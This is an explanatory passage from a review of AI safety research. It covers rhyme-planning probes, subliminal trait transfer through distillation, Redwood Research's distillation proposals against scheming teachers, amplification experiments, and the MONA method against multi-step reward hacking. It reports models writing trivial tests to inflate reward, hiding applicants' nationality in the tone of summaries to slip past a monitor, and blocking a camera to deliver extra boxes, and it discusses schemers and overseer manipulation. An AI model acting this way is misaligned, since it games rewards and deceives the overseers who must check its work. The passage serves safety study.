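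In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested for the difference in three families of openly available models. They first trained probes on the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the next token. In ordinary prose, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so the rhyme result isn't just a general ability to predict upcoming text.

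They then used activation patching to test whether the model relied on this information. For example, they took activations from a first line ending in "fear", patched them into a run where the line ended in "fright" instead, and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of outputs that switched rhymes when they patched every layer at once.

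| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information it had stored at the line break. Around layer 30, the information that determined the rhyme moved from the rhyme word to the line break, and patching layer 33 alone switched 63 per cent of the outputs. Five attention heads accounted for about 90 per cent of that effect. The other models contained the same kind of information at the line break, so probing alone would have suggested that they planned too, but they evidently relied on the rhyme word instead.

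The 63 per cent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a margin of about 15 points either way. Ma and Rui found the same contrast between models in a separate test, in which they pushed the activations toward another rhyme. They caution that patching may show what the model does with inserted information, not what it reads in normal use.

Even in the Gemma model, the evidence shows only that a rhyme sound is carried forward, which is less than a plan. The experiment doesn't show the model drafting two lines and comparing them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports some evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, tries out alternatives before it writes a line, but describes this as a limited form of planning. These studies didn't compare models with and without training on search results, so they don't show whether such training makes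 looking ahead more common.

### Whether a teacher's traits pass to its student

Distillation might also pass on a teacher's preferences and habits, which are separate from planning. A model can have a favourite animal or habitually flatter its users without ever working out the consequences of an answer.

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything but numbers, they fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before. Teachers that had learned harmful behaviour also passed some of it on, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

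The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation, in line with a theorem in the paper, shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student have the starting weights θ and the teacher the slightly different weights θ + δ. Their outputs then differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A small gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The inner product of that step with δ, which measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction, is a positive multiple of:

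δᵀJᵀJδ = ‖Jδ‖²

This can't be negative, whatever inputs produced the outputs. So, to a first approximation, imitating the teacher on lists of numbers never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, and usually moves it closer. The argument fails if the student starts from unrelated weights, because the same change δ has no particular meaning when applied to them. The calculation covers only small steps, so it doesn't determine how strongly any one trait will transfer.

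STaR meets the condition of a shared start because every round fine-tunes the original model on text written by a version of that model. Inspecting the rationales would therefore be a weak guarantee against transmitting unwanted traits, though the shared start isn't evidence that STaR transmits any.

Subliminal learning also doesn't show that a student model learns to plan from a teacher that plans. The teacher preferred owls because it was instructed to, and the student's answers show that it became more likely to favor owls, not that it searches for ways to promote them. A student could pick up a teacher's preference without its ability to plan ahead, just as a chess network can learn look-ahead from a search algorithm that has no such preference.

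### Distilling to leave traits behind

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* presents the opposite hope, that distillation could keep a strong model's abilities and remove its faults. Suppose reinforcement learning has made a model capable but also taught it *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways its developers didn't intend, such as tampering with the tests instead of fixing a program. The developers could train this model to behave properly on a selected set of tasks, filter out any remaining hacks, and have a weaker, trusted model imitate the filtered outputs.

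Redwood Research gives two reasons not to filter the hacks out of the original training. First, a large share of the original attempts may be partial hacks from which the model still learns something useful, so removing them would make it less capable. Second, reinforcement learning rewards any hack that a filter misses, so it trains the model to evade the filter. A finished model producing examples for a student isn't being trained this way, and because it already has the abilities, developers can choose which tasks it demonstrates them on.

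More speculatively, Redwood Research suggests that even if the teacher is a coherent schemer, meaning an AI that behaves well in order to pursue hidden aims later, its student might only predict what various schemers would do. Those schemers would all behave alike on the training tasks but differ elsewhere, and some would follow poor strategies that people could detect. The student might also generalize differently from a schemer after further training, since the agents it predicts have no control over its internals. But a very accurate student might confidently predict what its actual teacher would do, including on the rare occasion when the teacher would act against its developers.

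The plan can fail even if the student is as capable as its teacher. The filter may miss subtle bad examples, particularly if the teacher plants them on purpose. STaR had a benign version of this problem, because it checked only the answers and so kept faulty reasoning that reached the right one by luck. Even if every example is harmless, the student may end up with internals similar to the teacher's, because the teacher's exact choices reveal so much about how it works. Training a capable model might also tend to produce a schemer whatever the data, in which case distillation would produce another one.

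Subliminal learning makes the second of these failures more worrying in the case that Redwood Research treats as central. The way to distil what a model learned by reinforcement with the least compute is to train the base model it started from, which gives teacher and student the same starting weights. A student trained from a different base model would probably be safer in this respect, but it would have more to learn. Redwood Research rates these techniques as only "mildly to moderately promising", and suggests that, because distillation takes little compute, it could be repeated with different data to see which behaviour changes.

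It also considers what to do with a student that imitates a schemer without being one. Developers could also train it to imitate people or a weaker, trusted model, then restore its full ability with a small amount of reinforcement learning. The danger is that reinforcement learning selects for more capable behaviour, and the most capable behaviour the student can imitate is the schemer's. A test straight after distillation could then find a harmless imitator, and the goal-directed behaviour would appear only during the later reinforcement learning.

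## Experiments with amplification, approval and myopic training

Amplification and approval-directed agents began as proposals in essays. Researchers at OpenAI, and later at Google DeepMind, built small working versions of both. They tested how well these systems learn and whether myopic training prevents certain kinds of cheating, but gave much less attention to what the trained networks compute.

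### Amplification on algorithmic puzzles

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) ran the amplification loop on five kinds of puzzle. In each, a model X receives a set of facts and a question about them. In one task, the facts describe a rule that shuffles 64 items, and X has to find an item's position after as many as 63 shuffles. The other tasks are to evaluate a variable defined through a chain of other variables, add up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the root of the tree containing a given point, and find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links.

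An expert splits each question into easier ones. Five shuffles of item x, for example, can be written as:

σ⁵(x) = σ(σ²(σ²(x)))

The expert asks X where x ends up after two shuffles, then asks the same question about the item in X's answer. For the fifth and last shuffle, the expert asks a "primitive question", whose correct answer comes directly from the facts. Through training, X then learns to answer the five-shuffle question in one call. At first X answers at random, so the expert can solve only questions that need no help from X. X learns those answers, which lets the expert solve slightly harder questions, and so on.

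Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program as the expert. To call it less often, they trained a second network to imitate how it splits questions and combines answers. The program demonstrated this between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. Ordinary supervised learning, which trains a network on the correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the tasks in almost as few training steps as supervised learning, but used about twice the computation per question. The loop was therefore stable even though nobody gave X the answers to the hard questions.

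X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was copying, and errors can build up from one level to the next. If X were right 99 per cent of the time about two shuffles and nothing corrected its errors, it would be right about 98 per cent of the time for four shuffles and 85 per cent for thirty-two. In these puzzles, exact rules for splitting questions and true answers to the primitive questions helped keep errors down. Open-ended questions have neither, so the experiment hardly tests Yudkowsky's objection that amplification lacks an outside check.

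The shortest-path task is the most relevant to whether distilling a search produces a searcher. X suggests a first step towards a destination, and the program tries to improve on it by getting a second candidate, which half the time is a random neighbouring point. If both steps are possible, the program queries X for distances and keeps the candidate closer to the destination. (The printed algorithm measures the distance to the wrong point, apparently a misprint.) This procedure is a small search, and X trains on its results.

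Each network of links was new and random, so X couldn't have stored the answers. It had to work out distances from a map it had just received, like the route planner in the road example. Unlike the program, it couldn't call itself. It had six layers for processing the map and three for the question.

Christiano and colleagues note that X "might end up solving the task in a totally different way" from the expert. They consider this an advantage, because splitting a problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But it also leaves the safety of distillation untested, since nobody examined the method X learned, although a person can check every step of the expert's. The puzzles also provided little evidence about whether X had an aim of its own, because each question specified a destination and X learned to calculate the distance to it.

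The experiment also didn't test whether people can split up real problems in this way, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

### Later versions with language models

*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" method for training a language model to use software tools, but the method differs from Christiano's. A larger DeepSeek model produces five million records of multi-step tasks, and the smaller model learns from them. The training data also include three faulty versions of every correct command, such as one that books a flight for a date in the past. In a later stage, the smaller model learns to correct failed attempts with the help of the teacher's critiques:

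L = −Σ log P(corrected answer | task, failed answer, critique)

The better answers come from a stronger model rather than from repeated calls to the same one, so the method is closer to ordinary distillation with training in correcting mistakes.

Yu and colleagues came closer to one round of amplification when they trained a model to produce in one call the answer it had previously needed several calls to reach. STaR repeats its loop many times but relies on known correct answers. None of the three studies tests whether a person's judgement, extended through repeated calls to a model, remains intact after many rounds of distillation.

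### How MONA removes the reward for a long plan

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a form of approval-directed training called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own. For instance, an agent might first weaken a test and then pass it.

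Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximizes:

r(s,a) + E[all later rewards]

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's present opinion:

r(s,a) + approval(s,a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, so a myopic system could prefer an action worth 12 later to one worth 5 now. The training code cuts each recorded episode into single steps before it updates the network, so a reward at step two can't make the action at step one more likely.

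In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the foresight it removes "foresight-via-optimization" and the foresight the overseer supplies "foresight-via-reward".

The paper also proves that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. An agent has an incentive to control something only if its action can affect its reward through that thing, and under MONA its action can't affect its reward through any later state or reward. The agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a future cheat, though it can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

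### Three ways to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In *Test-driven Development*, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second copy of Gemini scores the tests for validity and correctness but is not instructed to check whether they cover the whole problem. For one problem, the model had to write a function that removes consecutive duplicates from a list. Under ordinary training, it wrote tests that checked only whether an empty list stays empty, then a function that always returns an empty list.

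The reward for the tests has a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. The following scores are invented, and leave out small penalties for matters such as long code:

| Strategy | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. MONA scores the first step alone, so it favours the thorough tests, which score 0.09 against 0.08 for the trivial ones. In the actual experiment, with ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote code that did better on held-out, high-quality tests.

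MONA's advantage in the invented example depends on a difference of 0.01. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, what would happen if the rater cared only about correctness. Trivial tests would then score as well as thorough ones, and MONA would give the model no reason to prefer either. Lindner answered that the model would be unlikely to start with trivial tests, and that the rater probably had some preference for comprehensive ones. His team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the extra reward for preparing a cheat, but the overseer or the model's existing habits must still favor the honest step.

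In *Loan Application*, the model summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately made the data unfair, so that nationality predicts the "correct" decision every time, while cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

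The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the ordinary model scored well above that, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, it wrote a summary praising a very low ratio of debt to income. For an English teacher with identical finances, it wrote one warning that the margin was extremely thin. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on applications, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

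*Camera Dropbox* is a small grid on which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then deliver both. The overseer's approval is based on the calculated value of a policy that does the job as intended. Agents trained to optimize only one step at a time didn't learn to block the camera. Agents blocked it more often as training optimized over more future steps.

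Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on this grid. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from their released data:

| Training | Blocks the camera and delivers both | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm the published contrast, but they do not come from an independent repeat of the training. In the original experiment, two of three ordinary runs learned the hack.

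An agent might avoid a hack only because it never tries it. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started another run from a network that always blocked the camera. After training with MONA, the network delivered one box instead, and this took about as many steps as training a new network. Removing the incentive was therefore enough to undo the hack, at least in this small environment.

### The cost in performance

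MONA nearly always earns less measured reward than ordinary training, because ordinary training optimizes the total and MONA doesn't. Earning less was an improvement in these environments, since the highest totals came from cheating. But Farquhar and colleagues chose environments with flawed rewards, so the results don't measure how much MONA would lose on a task with a good reward. When a reader asked for such tests, they replied that they had tried more realistic settings early in the project but had found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models.

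"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that an agent trained with MONA earns at least as much as an expert on average, if approval equals the expected later reward under the expert's policy. The agent improves on the expert by one step, much as a value-only chess player tries each move and uses a learned evaluation to judge the resulting position. If the approval comes from an optimal policy, the agent will be optimal too. Training with MONA can therefore produce an agent better than its overseer, if the overseer can recognize a good action that it would not have found.

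The usual example of what MONA might lose is Move 37, an unexpected move by AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Farquhar and colleagues say a system trained with MONA would have great difficulty learning it, because its value surprised people. Filan is less sure, because Lee Sedol thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and commentators soon began to see its point. Filan adds that some of the new openings found by Go programs make sense to people only after they see the next ten moves.

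He suggested training a Go program on the judgements of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed that amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected the program to become much better than its overseer, because judging a move is easier than coming up with one. The experiment would show how much performance is lost by relying on an overseer's foresight, in a game where the final result is clear.

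A reader of the blog post asked whether the overseer could just choose the actions itself. A co-author replied that performance on the true objective rose during training, even though the agent and its rater were versions of the same model. This suggests that the agent learned to do something its rater couldn't do at the start. The two weren't on equal terms, though. In the coding task, the researchers left room for improvement by telling the agent, but not the rater, that it was a bad programmer. The agent also got feedback from running its code. Nobody reported a direct comparison with an overseer that chooses the actions itself.

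### Approval that passes on a hack

MONA prevents an agent from learning a multi-step reward hack from later rewards, but the agent can still learn one from the approval if it already contains the result of planning ahead.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with the loan task. They replaced the overseer's opinion of a summary with the outcome of a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made a decision. The result of that decision became the approval. Training still optimized only one step, but the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, because this helped the frozen model decide "correctly". Hacking returned because the approval now depended on the consequences of the agent's action.

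The MONA paper therefore describes a range of possible approval signals. At the safer end, the overseer predicts whether an action would help if the overseer then finished the job. A less restrictive overseer judges how useful the action would be if the agent continued. Less restrictive still, a research team or prediction market makes the forecast, or a simulator plays out what would happen. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real result and does the same calculations as ordinary reinforcement learning, which removes MONA's protection entirely.

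Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that an overseer can make the same mistake by imagining the future. In his example, as Filan recounts it, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, expects to like it or expects it to sell well, and approves the paragraph without realizing that the book will be propaganda. The approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan, even though no later reward reaches that step.

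Lindner agreed that a policy that cheats in this way could be the best under MONA's training signal, but thought training was unlikely to find it. A learner that changes in small steps has to be rewarded for the early parts of the plan, which usually look odd or pointless to people. Filan answered with a deliberately unrealistic story in which small steps are enough. An AI makes a chemical that slightly clouds its overseer's judgement. The overseer foresees happily approving later, so approves now. A slightly stronger chemical then earns a little more approval. Lindner accepted that MONA would fail in this story and said the question was how often reality would resemble it.

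They also agreed that the most dangerous overseer is one who can predict a good result but not the bad way of reaching it. An overseer who can't foresee that a step will lead to a good result gives it no credit, and one who sees exactly how it will do so can reject it. Lindner conceded that a prediction market could be the dangerous kind, because traders might correctly bet on a high score without revealing where it will come from. Filan added the case of an overseer who approves the creation of a company or program because it will optimize the right measure, but can't foresee its methods.

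### Making the overseer stronger

A system limited to its overseer's foresight looks safer because it has no training incentive to follow plans that the overseer can't understand. But an overseer with little foresight limits what the system can do. One reader of the blog post suggested that the judges be copies of the agent with more time to think, so that they improve as the agent does. This would combine MONA with amplification, and the judges would become increasingly capable planners.

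In a hypothetical example of what could go wrong, an agent can either finish a job honestly for a reward of 1, or take two preparatory steps, each with a reward of -0.01, and then cheat for a reward of 2. The approval for a preparatory step is the total reward the overseer would earn by continuing from the resulting situation. The first overseer always finishes honestly, and each round's agent becomes the overseer for the next round.

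| Round | At the start | After one preparatory step | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest (1 against 0.99) | Honest (1 against 0.99) | Cheat (2 against 1) |
| 2 | Honest (1 against 0.99) | Prepare (1.99 against 1) | Cheat (2 against 1) |
| 3 | Prepare (1.98 against 1) | Prepare (1.99 against 1) | Cheat (2 against 1) |

Each round optimizes only one step, but by the third round the agent plans the whole cheat from the beginning. This is policy iteration, the process by which AlphaZero improves, applied to a flawed reward. Three rounds have the same result as a single round of training that looks three steps ahead.

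A person could stop a multi-step cheat by refusing to approve a preparatory step they see no good reason for. An amplified overseer might do this even better, because with more foresight it can also see that the final reward comes from cheating. The outcome depends on whether overseers judge the plan itself or just forecast its score. Even if the strongest overseers would recognize the cheat, one that improves gradually might first be able to predict the reward but not how the plan obtains it.

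Two other problems can arise with any overseer. An agent can cheat within a single step, as some of the coding models did by writing a separate rule for every test. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be easier to detect, because an agent has less opportunity to mislead people in one step. An agent might also have goals that its rewards never encouraged, perhaps from earlier training. It could then reason about its situation and choose a single action that commits its later selves to those goals. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern but not an inevitable outcome.

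### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from an exact calculation of the right behaviour, which no real overseer could supply. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced that calculation with two simple classifiers. One predicted the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it was part of the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

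In the best reported run, the agent never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, so nearly all the other attempts must have failed. Heath acknowledges that this is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push one box into the hole has little chance of managing a more complicated trick. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, a tiny fraction of the original training, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent, or it might bring the hack back.

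The result shows that MONA's near-perfect score with ideal approval may not carry over to a learned overseer. It doesn't establish whether the classifiers were too inaccurate to teach the task or the training was too short.

### After the approval changes

None of these experiments froze a network trained with approval and then withdrew or reversed that approval to see whether the network kept pursuing the old result. The closest is the run that began with a camera-blocking network. There the new approval changed the behaviour by changing the weights, so the run doesn't show how a finished network would respond to an overseer who changes their mind.

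Freezing a Camera Dropbox agent and switching off the overseer would reveal little. The agent receives only the board as input, so it would act as before whether it had a goal or just habits. A more informative test would use a language model that can read about the change. Researchers could tell it that the overseer no longer wants the old result, block its usual way of producing that result, and leave a less obvious way open. A model guided by approval should stop, and one running on habit might repeat its usual action and fail. If the model instead used the less obvious way, that would be evidence of a goal that persisted after the approval ended. Researchers could strengthen the test by looking for an internal representation of the result and altering it, as others have done with future moves in Leela.
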